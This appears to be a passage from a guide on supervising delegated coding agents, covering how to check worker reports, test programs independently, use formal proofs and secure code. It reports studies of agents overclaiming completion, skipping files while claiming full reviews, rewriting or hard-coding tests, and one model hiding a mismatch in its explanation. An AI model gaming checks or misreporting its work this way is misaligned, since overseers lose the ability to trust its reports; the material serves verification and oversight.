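If everything passes, the lead can continue with the next requirement. If an old feature has failed, adding another feature will make the fault harder to find. When one function has grown very large, the lead can use a turn to split it up without adding features or changing the tests. None of these studies tested this step, but erosion built up when agents received only requests for new behaviour.

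A correction makes sense when the program runs and the fault is narrow. The message should list every failing behaviour, with what happened and what should have happened. It should leave out guesses about the cause unless the lead has confirmed them. Second corrections rarely worked in FeatureLoop, so one failed correction is usually a good reason to try something else.

Restarting in a fresh context keeps the code but discards the conversation. This suits a worker that keeps returning to the wrong feature, as on delta, or one whose conversation is full of cancelled requirements. It does not fix badly structured code, which kept getting worse in *SlopCodeBench* even though every checkpoint started a new conversation.

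Going back to an earlier version discards the faulty code too. This is the best option when a change has broken several features, or when a correction has made things worse. It only works if the lead or the harness saves a version after every sound turn. It usually makes sense to start a fresh context at the same time, because the old conversation describes edits that no longer exist.

Shen and colleagues did not test restarts, but their results provide some indirect support for going back to an earlier version of the code. Agents could solve 57% of the failed rounds when they started from correct code. However, that code came from the benchmark's reference solution, and a worker's earlier version may contain faults that the tests missed.

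For the trading bot that overspends, the lead could send one correction: "Partial fills are missing from the daily total. Count the amount actually spent on each one, and keep the £10,000 limit." If the bot still overspends, the lead should restore the version from before partial fills and send a new worker the original request with the spending limit in the same message.

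## Checking what the worker says it has done

Suppose the new worker replies that partial fills now count towards the £10,000 limit and that every test passes. In Claude Code, the lead receives this report but not the commands the worker ran. If the report is wrong, the lead may build the next feature on faulty code and tell the person that the limit works.

### False reports in real projects

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents. A language model picked out the moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed cases that the conversation didn't support. Of the 16,118 problems that remained, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work, typically by claiming success too early.

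Misreporting grew as a share of problems between February 2025 and April 2026, even as problems became rarer overall. Part of the growth may reflect a shift towards command-line agents, where misreporting made up 26.7% of problems, compared with 20.4% in code editors. Within each group, the rise was too small to be statistically clear. The study includes only problems that developers noticed and objected to.

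Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined these false reports more closely. They started from 1,221 of the problems that Tang and colleagues had labelled as misreporting. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Comparing the claims with the agents' own records, they could classify 339 of them:

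| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request was unchanged. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14. |
| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one component for silent audio, although nothing it had observed isolated the cause. |
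| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had covered the previous version. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. In many of these cases the agent had done real work, and the 225 passing tests in the first example were genuine. A lead that looks only for signs of activity would therefore accept many false reports.

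To measure how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues drew 500 other sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 usable reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. A wrong total counts the same as a failed deployment, so the figure doesn't mean that 37% of the work was useless. It may also be too low, because some claims lacked the evidence needed to judge them.

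After a user challenged a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.71 minutes of agent time. The median time was 5.57 minutes, as a few long cases raised the average. These figures exclude the time the agent spent waiting for the user's next message, so they understate how long the process took for the user.

### How FaithDetector compares claims with records

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to check a report. It works in four steps:

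1. It takes the complete report, together with the conversation and tool records from before the agent wrote it.
2. It picks out the claims that the records could confirm or contradict.
3. It compares each claim with the relevant records. The four categories guide this step, for example by prompting a check that a test result belongs to the right version.
4. It labels each claim as faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and its reasons.

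For comparison, the same model received the same material with the single question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly drawn reports.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Single question |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Precision: share of alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

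F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

FaithDetector's F1 is 2 × 0.909 × 0.870 / (0.909 + 0.870) ≈ 0.889 for unfaithful claims and 0.972 for faithful ones, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Recall on unfaithful claims matters more to a lead, and at 0.870, FaithDetector still misses about one in eight of them.

For example, it caught a claim that a list had "infinite scroll", when the saved code loaded more items only after the user pressed a button. It also raised some unnecessary alarms, such as objecting that nobody had confirmed the existence of a file that a successful installation command normally creates.

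FaithDetector can judge a claim only from the records it receives. If an agent never tested a rejected order, the records can't show how the program handles one. The scores above exclude claims with missing evidence, so the detector may do worse on poorly documented work. To check delegated work, it would also need the worker's own records from the harness.

### Reviews that skip files

A review is especially easy to misreport, because it may leave no changed files to inspect. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested for such misreporting with OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five review tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a check of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a review of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next sprint.

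Each task contains planted defects. The payments service has 221 files and four defects, including a function that handles a batch of accounts but checks permission only for the first one. The files for each task fit in every proprietary model's context, so a lack of space can't explain any files those models skip.

Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models, usually 20 times per task. They counted a file as read if even one line that appeared in no other file had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, the agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A model acting as judge then compared each final report with the list of files read. Of the incomplete reviews:

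- 52.8% claimed that the agent had read everything.
- 27.5% left the gap unmentioned, although the prompt had asked the agent to report how it scoped its review.
- 19.6% admitted the gap.

The first two groups make up the 80.4% that Smyth and colleagues call misleading. A lead that looked only for false statements would miss the second group. Grok-4.6, for example, made an explicit false claim in 10% of its incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in another 66%.

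When agents falsely claimed that a review was complete, they missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% when they covered every file. The difference was largely because they had read less. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 1.8% when they hadn't. When agents disclosed a gap in a review, they missed even more defects, 76.8%, but readers knew that some files remained unread.

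These rates don't apply to ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files and scattered the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### Requiring or forbidding workers

In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues tested whether delegation makes reviews more complete and reports more accurate. They used three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models on the same five tasks. One prompt told the agent to give substantial parts of the review to workers and combine their findings, and the other told it to do everything itself. Each model ran each task 20 times with each prompt, for a total of 1,200 runs, and every agent followed the instruction. A file counted as read if either the lead or a worker had read it.

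| Result | Workers forbidden | Workers required |
|---|---|---|
| Files read, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews that missed at least one file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Workers made the reviews much better. Claude Opus 5 reported 95.7% of the defects with workers and 69.7% without them. But when a review was still incomplete, the lead was less likely to disclose this if it had used workers. The change was clear for the Claude models, where the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 65% to 88%. For the GPT models, that share was already 95% without workers and reached 98% with them.

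The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% doesn't prove that delegation makes an agent less honest. Workers turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and the reviews that stayed incomplete may have been different from the start. For example, they may have missed only a file or two.

Many reviews that mentioned no gap were incomplete. If we assume that complete reviews never mention one, 534 reviews done without workers mentioned no gap, and 276 of them (52%) had skipped files. Such reviews were more trustworthy when workers were used, but 183 of 588 (31%) had still skipped files.

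The type of misleading report also changed, with explicit false claims falling from 207 to 98 and silent omissions rising from 69 to 85. One plausible reason for the rise is that a lead can't disclose a gap its workers never reported. The totals do not separate leads that repeated a worker's false claim from leads that made the claim themselves.

### Claims that pass through the lead

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, warns that the model may relay workers' claims to users without verifying them. The warning comes from a review in which another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, compared a draft of the card with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested this problem. Anthropic called the review broadly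 reasonable and said it planned to analyse such settings in future. The published warning gives no rate for the behaviour.

The card compares models on false completion claims, which it defines as claiming that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. On its measures of misleading users, Opus 5 did about as well as earlier Claude models or better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim completion. Its executive summary does not mention relayed claims. A model can become more accurate about its own work and still repeat a worker's mistake, so the checks are still necessary.

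Software that an agent builds can also produce false claims. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents create, extend or tune other agents, and compared their final reports with their records. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on newly created agents and 3 of 19 on tuned ones. All nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the reports of partial failure, so in this small sample those reports were more reliable than claims of success.

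The builders delivered 33 extended agents, 13 of which reported results that contradicted their own logs or saved data. One, based on the documentation tool OpenWiki, left four of its five required outputs empty in every test and still reported the run as complete. A trading agent with a similar fault could report placing an order that the exchange never received.

A program can fail even when the worker's report on it is accurate. The records contradicted only one in seven reports on newly created agents, but those agents scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on tests their builders couldn't see. The lead therefore has to test the program as well as check the report.

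### Mistakes, overclaims and deception

An overclaim is a statement in a work report that the agent's own records contradict, whatever the agent's reason for making it. The wrong count of to-do files looks like a simple slip. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real application, then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The test result was real but didn't justify that assurance, and the plugin hung when the user tried it.

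Checking a log of the files the agent read will miss some errors. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. The model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. A log would show that the model had read the file, so only a second check of the proof would find the error.

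Calling a false report deceptive requires evidence that the model had worked out the truth before writing something else. Anthropic found one such case while monitoring Opus 5. The model had to calculate a company's working capital, which is its liquid assets minus its short-term debts. It got $3,300, which was not among the multiple-choice answers, so it chose $3,600. In its private reasoning, the model noted that showing the debts would reveal the mismatch, and it left them out of the explanation.

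Anthropic saw misleading answers at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. That figure counts only what the monitoring caught, so it can't be compared directly with the 37% of reports that contained an unfaithful claim. The 37% also includes slips and claims that went beyond the evidence, so it isn't a rate of lying.

### Why training might reward false reports

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. If the grader relies on the final report, a model that falsely claims to have read 221 files can score as well as one that read them, with far less work. An honest report of a partial review might even score lower. Smyth and colleagues offer this as one explanation for overclaiming.

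They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always finished them. Every report of completion would then have been true, and the model could have learned to report completion without learning that the report depends on having done the work. The problem would appear only on longer or more tedious tasks, which the model might not finish.

Some evidence fits these explanations. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The remedy may have been too narrow, or the graders may not have been the main cause.

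Tang and colleagues suggest that a similar explanation might account for the growing share of misreporting, but neither group tested it. Researchers could test it directly by training copies of one model with different graders, one that reads only the final report and one that also checks the records, and comparing how often each copy overclaims.

### What to check before accepting a report

To catch a false report, a lead needs records that the worker did not write, such as the harness's log of commands, the list of changes in the repository, and the output of a test that the lead runs itself. It doesn't need to know why the report is false. Smyth and colleagues found which files the workers in OverclaimBench had read by checking the sessions that the coding products saved, so a harness could give a lead the same information.

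| Claim in the report | Record to check | What the lead should confirm |
|---|---|---|
| "I reviewed every file." | Command log | The files whose contents reached the worker match the full list of files. |
| "All tests pass." | Command log, then a rerun | The log shows the full command and output, and the tests pass on the current code. |
| "I updated all seven places." | File difference | All seven changes are there, and no unrelated file has changed. |
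| "The fix is live." | Deployment log | The version now running contains the fix. |
| "The bug is fixed." | Rerun of the failing case | The original steps no longer produce the error in the real program. |
| "The cause was a timeout." | Test that changes only the timeout | The fault appears and disappears with the change. Otherwise the cause is a guess. |

Checking every sentence this closely would use up much of what delegation saves. A sensible order is:

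1. Ask the worker to state, for each result, which version it checked, under what conditions, and what it did not check.
2. Have the harness attach the command log and the file difference, so that the worker can't leave out an inconvenient line.
3. Check the claims that the next decision depends on. Before a release, that includes every claim about tests, security and the running version.
4. If one claim turns out to be false, check the rest of the report. Most of the affected reports in Yang and colleagues' random sample had more than one.
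5. Keep the work that the records support, and correct the false claim wherever the lead has already copied it, such as in a progress file.
6. When reporting to the person, separate the results that the lead has checked from those it is passing on.

A second agent with a fresh context can do much of the checking in step 3 if it receives the worker's records, but FaithDetector's recall suggests that the agent will miss some false claims. The lead should also rerun the tests for anything that moves money.

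Suppose the worker that wrote `charge_customer` reports that the function is complete and all tests pass. The command log shows a passing run of `pytest tests/test_charge.py` at 14:02, but the worker edited `billing/charge.py` again at 14:05, so the passing result is for an older version. The lead reruns the tests, and the one with two simultaneous requests now fails because the function sends two charges. The lead should keep the function, mark it as unfinished and send the worker the failing output.

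## Testing the program independently

Rerunning the tests for `charge_customer` shows whether the current code passes them, but the worker wrote those tests. If it misunderstood the job, the tests may contain the same mistake as the code.

Suppose a worker has to write a program that splits a bill equally and rounds each share to the cent. For $100.00 and three people, the program charges each person $33.33. The worker's test checks that the first share is $33.33, and it passes. But the shares add up to $99.99, one cent short of the bill.

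A correct program might charge the first person $33.34 and the others $33.33. The worker's test would fail on this program, and a worker told to make every test pass might put the fault back.

### High scores on visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests can overstate a program's quality. Their 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agent can run one set of tests as often as it likes, and each of those tests covers a single feature. A hidden set combines the features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test does both at once. The specification already requires every combination, so a program that follows it should pass both sets. The gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

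Δ = s<sub>visible</sub> − s<sub>hidden</sub>

Visible scores were close to perfect in most setups, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. The gap tended to grow with the size of the job. When the reference version had under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Weaker models had larger gaps, and longer runs did not reliably close them.

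Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, which usually means passing a check without doing the intended job. One agent clearly did this. Its "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Other programs had features that worked separately but did not share data, which could easily be an honest mistake. The gap therefore measures how much the visible tests missed and can't be read as the rate of cheating.

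Hidden tests can also miss problems. METR found that agents do worse when their work is judged holistically, which suggests that some code passes the tests but is still unfit to merge.

### Agents that fit or alter the tests

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several ways agents tamper with the tests on bug-fixing tasks. An agent may edit a test, change its expected output or mark it to be skipped. It may also leave the tests unchanged and write code that works only for the inputs they use. In a fix for Carbon, a date library, the agent built its logic around the results the visible tests expected.

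ImpossibleBench measures cheating on software tests by giving agents tasks they can pass only by cheating. *Truthgate* (2026) reports that frontier models often pass these tasks, especially those from real software projects. Some agents changed the tests. Others hard-coded answers for the tested inputs, or changed how the program checks equality so that a wrong answer counted as equal to the right one.

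Prohibiting such tricks only partly prevents them. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents setting up a project sometimes made substitutes for missing packages so that the setup check would pass. They did this less when told not to, but it still happened.

The lead therefore needs tests that the worker can't change. The harness can restore the test files from a protected copy before each run that counts. It should also keep some tests out of the worker's workspace. One trick described in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) is for an agent to open the file of test cases and write code that returns the listed answers.

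Some changes to tests are legitimate. For example, the $33.33 test must be removed once the split is correct. The worker should propose such a change separately from its code so the lead can compare it with the requirement.

### Example tests and tests from the specification

An example test checks one input against one expected result. It is easy to write and quick to run, and its failures are easy to understand. It is the natural way to record a known bug, or a decision such as which person pays the extra cent, but it doesn't show whether the program handles other inputs correctly.

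The next step up is to have a different agent write the tests. This agent starts with a fresh context and receives the requirements and function names but not the code, so it can't copy the worker's assumptions from the program. *SpecBench* suggests asking it for tests that combine features, since those exposed faults that single-feature tests missed.

When one of these tests fails, either the test or the code may be wrong. The lead should check the requirements to decide which, and ask the person if the requirements don't make this clear.

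Having a separate agent write the tests does not help when the requirement itself is faulty. For a $100 bill shared by three people, "Split the bill equally and round each share to the cent" could lead any agent to expect three shares of $33.33, which add up to one cent too little. Two copies of one model may also fill a gap in the requirements with the same guess. The method is worthwhile on most jobs that have a clear written specification, because it needs only one more worker and produces tests that the lead can reuse after every later change.

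### Property tests

A property test states a rule that must hold for every valid input, and ordinary software generates the inputs. For the bill, the obvious rule is that the shares add up to the total. With three people, the worker's program breaks this rule whenever the total in cents is not a multiple of three, as with $100.00, so a few dozen random totals would almost certainly expose the fault. Many testing tools then look for the simplest input that fails, which here is one cent split between two people.

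Random inputs are much less effective against rare faults. If a fault affects a share p of the inputs, the chance that k random tests find it is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

For a fault that affects one input in a thousand, 100 tests have about a 10% chance of finding it, and 3,000 tests have a 95% chance. It helps to add likely trouble spots by hand, such as zero, one cent and the largest amount allowed.

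The rule also has to be strong enough. A program that charges one person $100.00 and the others nothing satisfies the first rule perfectly. A second rule, that no two shares may differ by more than a cent, excludes it. The following Python function satisfies both rules. It works in whole cents, and the first few people each pay one cent more if the total doesn't divide evenly:

```python
def split(total, people):
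    base, extra = divmod(total, people)
    return [base + 1] * extra + [base] * (people - extra)
```

Property tests are useful when someone can state a rule for the output without repeating the calculation. They are less useful when the right answer depends on many special cases, because the test then has to reimplement the program.

### Differential tests

If another version of the program exists, its outputs can serve as the expected results. A differential test runs both versions on the same input and compares the outputs, as agents did on ProgramBench with the reference program. This can cover thousands of cases without anyone working out the answers.

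The drawback is that many differences are harmless. If an old billing program gave the extra cent to the last person and the new one gives it to the first, most three-way bills will differ, although both results are acceptable. *SmartOracle* (Srinivasan, Menzies and d'Amorim, 2026) describes this problem in JavaScript engines, the programs that run code in web browsers. A simple comparison on 50 processor cores produced over 10,000 differences in two days. In one typical case, some engines displayed a function with its name and others displayed it without, and the language standard allows either.

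SmartOracle uses several agents to sort the differences. One finds the piece of code responsible, another looks up what the standard requires, and a third runs code to check the conclusion. It found 84% of the real bugs in a historical collection, with a false positive rate of 18%, and eight new bugs in current engines.

Even those rates leave many false alarms to check if real bugs are rare. If 100 of the 10,000 differences were real bugs, an 84% detection rate would catch 84 of them, but an 18% false positive rate would also flag about 1,780 of the other 9,900. Grouping similar differences first reduces the work, although Srinivasan and colleagues say a novice may still need over 30 minutes per group.

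A differential test also misses every fault that the two versions share. If the old billing program loses the same cent as the new one, their outputs match and the test passes. The method is most useful when a firm replaces a trusted program or rewrites code without intending to change what it does.

### Inserting faults to test the tests

A set of tests that always passes may be too weak to detect faults. Mutation testing software checks for this by making small deliberate changes to a working program, one at a time, and running the tests on each altered copy. If every test still passes on a copy, the tests have missed the fault.

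The table shows three such faults in the `split` function. The example test checks that the last of three people pays $33.33 of a $100.00 bill.

| Inserted fault | Example test | Shares add up to the total | Shares differ by at most one cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays the extra cents | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| The first person pays all the extra cents | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The last people pay the extra cents instead of the first | Caught | Missed | Missed |

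Each test catches exactly one fault. The second fault shows up only when there are two or more extra cents, as with $100.01, so the example test can't detect it. The third may not be a fault. If the requirements don't specify who pays the extra cent, the lead should ask the person.

The usual summary is the mutation score:

mutation score = faults caught / (faults inserted − harmless changes)

A harmless change leaves the program's behaviour the same, so no test can catch it. Someone has to identify these changes, which can take time. Rerunning the tests for every fault also takes time. If each run takes 30 seconds, testing 1,000 faults takes more than eight hours on one machine.

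A program can have a high mutation score and still be incomplete, because mutation testing only inserts faults into code that exists. If the worker forgot refunds entirely, there is no refund code to alter. The method is worth using on code that moves money or checks permission, where the lead relies heavily on a passing result. Running it only on lines that have just changed reduces the computing time.

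### Review by another model

A reviewer can notice problems that no test covers, such as a missing permission check. The reviewer's success depends heavily on how much it reads, as Smyth and colleagues found using planted defects.

False alarms are the other drawback. Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in open-source projects. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, then assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity. These figures do not measure how many flaws the model missed.

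Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) says that finding flaws is now easy to split among many agents, and that most of the difficulty is in confirming, ranking and fixing them. A lead agent can reduce this work by asking the reviewer for a failing test with each finding. A finding without a test may still be right, but it should be checked more closely.

Choosing a reviewer from a different developer may help, because models with different training may miss different faults. The benefit depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of faults would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same faults.

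Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 to audit a benchmark for provably correct code. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's authors had accepted. The audit is good evidence for automated review, but the combined total can't show how much each model family added. A team can measure this by planting faults in its own code and comparing which ones each reviewer finds.

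Review by a fresh agent takes little enough effort to use on almost any change that matters. It should not replace a test where one is possible, because a reviewer may judge the same code differently on another day, unlike a well-made test.

### Formal proof

A proof can cover every input at once. For the `split` function, division with a remainder guarantees that

total = people × base + extra

The function charges base + 1 cents to the first "extra" people and base cents to everyone else, so the shares add up to

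extra × (base + 1) + (people − extra) × base = people × base + extra = total

This rule holds for every whole number of cents from zero up and every positive number of people. The property test checks the rule only for the inputs it uses.

In formal verification, someone states such a rule in a precise language, and a person or a model writes the proof. A proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq, then verifies every step. It rejects an invalid proof however convincing the accompanying text is, so the lead doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

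Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to try to make it crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests' expected outcomes into formal properties, Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts the resulting proof code at a billion lines.

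As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, each proof shows that a test program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It applies under these conditions:

- The program starts from one of 239 specified entry points in the libraries.
- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs as a single thread, in a version compiled for RISC-V processors.
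- Linux behaves as the project's model assumes, and the program has a fixed amount of memory.

Within these bounds, the result is far stronger than years of fuzz testing, which can only try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. It does not show that the libraries return correct answers. A billing library with the same kind of proof could still turn $100.00 into $99.99, because losing a cent is not a crash. Claude also had to patch bugs in some of the code first, and the project found no proof for some other targets.

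Other projects have proved properties of code for more common processors. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's main software library, using its machine code for the ARM processors found in most phones. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use.

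### Proofs of the wrong rule

A proof shows only that a program satisfies the stated rule, so a wrong program can pass if the rule is too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in Dafny, a language that combines code with formal rules. The function should return the largest number in a list, but its rule requires only that the result not be negative. Dafny therefore accepts a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

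Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating verified code. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no rule about their result, so Dafny had mostly confirmed basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% had a rule that referred to a definition in the separate specification, though this is a strict measure, because a rule can be useful without such a reference.

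Their own method requires a link between each proof and the specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests. If the tests were right, most of these failures probably came from rules that did not capture the task.

A rule can also exclude cases it should cover. *VERINA* (2025) includes a task in which k may equal the number of distinct values in a list. A model wrote the condition as "less than" instead of "at most", so a proof based on it would not cover valid inputs where k equals that number.

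Every proof also depends on assumptions about things outside the rule being proved. The Ethereum Foundation examined one company's claim to have verified a system for checking computations. The claim assumed, among other things, that the company had translated the processor's official description correctly and that certain lookup tables were right. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' Signal project, about 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. A checker can verify the proof, but a person has to review the 26,000 lines or trust them.

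Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification firm, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that choosing the right rules and models is now harder than writing the proofs. Some requirements may not fit the chosen language, a point Wayne makes about TLA+, a popular language for checking software designs, in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026). A rule such as "the explanation of the bill should be clear" needs a human reader to check it.

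A lead can test a specification much as it tests code. It can apply the rule to wrong answers, such as $100.00, $0.00 and $0.00 for the split bill, and confirm that the rule rejects them. It should also try correct answers and unusual valid inputs, in case the rule is too strict.

### When stronger checks pay

Formal proof suits small, stable pieces of code that must follow an exact rule and whose failure would be serious. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, used a model of its system to prove that any transaction the system accepts can pay at least its processing fees when it runs. Writing the proof by hand took four person-weeks in July 2025. The company now expects coding agents could do more than 95% of the work.

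Writing a specification takes less work per program when many programs can share it. Theorem's *lf-lean* gives the example of translation between languages, where people can define a faithful translation once and apply that definition to every new task. A trading strategy that changes each week can't reuse a specification in this way.

Differential testing also works well with proof, because a proof about an inaccurate copy of a program would reveal little about the program itself. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from the main Python interpreter into Lean. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent, which had not written the copy, then had to accept the work. The project has covered 4,071 functions, or 16% of the interpreter, and produced 418 bug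 reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

Tests and other supporting material can outgrow the program itself. *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Davis, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) describes DocAble, a document-accessibility system that agents built over about 20 weeks. By the end, it had 540,000 lines of product code and 1.6 million lines of supporting material, including tests, models, documentation and automatic controls. The supporting material was smaller than the product early on, but it grew because quality fell as the agents produced changes faster than one engineer could review them. DocAble is a single project without a comparison group, so the threefold ratio is not a target, but it suggests that budgeting only for the code can leave out much of the work.

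For `charge_customer`, a separate agent should write tests from the specification, including a property test that sends repeated and simultaneous requests in many orders and checks that each `payment_id` produces at most one charge. The lead can then remove the code that blocks repeated requests and confirm that the test fails. A proof of the same rule might be worthwhile once the function has stopped changing. However, the proof would depend on an assumption about how the payment company's system behaves when the connection drops, which only a test against that system can check.

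## Keeping the code and the agents' access secure

Even if `charge_customer` never charges anyone twice, it might let one customer pay with another's saved card. A flaw that an attacker can exploit is called a vulnerability. Ordinary tests often miss vulnerabilities because they check what a program does for honest users.

The agents that build the program are a security risk separate from vulnerabilities in its code. An agent with access to a live database can damage it by mistake or because someone has tricked it with hostile text. A lead needs checks for both the code and the agents' access, because securing one doesn't secure the other.

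### How often working code is secure

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task removed the code that had contained the vulnerability, and the agent had to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

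The models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a tool that imports archives, wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because its code read uploaded files with a library's default loader, which is unsafe for untrusted files. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe loader.

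How often agents wrote working, secure code depended heavily on the type of flaw. They succeeded in 34.3% of attempts when the danger was a memory error, which a check inside the function can prevent, but in only 0.7% when the danger was revealing private information. A model can't work out from the code alone who should be allowed to see a record, so the lead has to state such rules. For the payment function, one rule would be "A customer may use only cards saved to their own account."

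These rates depend heavily on the tasks. Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with complicated fixes in large projects. On two older benchmarks, whose solutions average about ten lines, *PRECEPT* (2026) found that 79.7% to 81.9% of the working code from three coding agents was secure. The comparable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on Wu and colleagues' harder benchmark is about 28%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of such studies, lists a similarly low result on another benchmark, where 57% of one agent's solutions worked but 11.8% were secure.

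Reminding an agent to write secure code helps. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks with working, secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 16 percentage points for two other models, but by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The code worked about as often as before. Such a short sentence is worth including in every instruction, but most tasks still ended without secure code, and the reminder hardly helped with private information.

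At least one of the six models wrote working, secure code for 44% of the tasks. This gives some support to having a model from a different developer review the code, although six attempts by one model might also have produced working, secure code for more tasks than a single attempt.

### Copying flaws from existing code

Agents usually read a project before adding to it, and they may copy its vulnerabilities. In November 2026, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested whether they do by repeating the same tasks and changing only how secure the surrounding code was (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026).

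In 96 tasks, the agent wrote the backend of a new web application, the part that runs on the server. The project already contained up to five finished applications that the agent didn't need for its task. When these existing applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was 3.4 percentage points lower, on average, than when there were no existing applications. Existing applications that were secure raised this share by 4.4 points.

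The effect was much larger in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. The agent had to fill in missing code at the site of a known memory error, and similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary check or lacked it. When the similar code lacked the check, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

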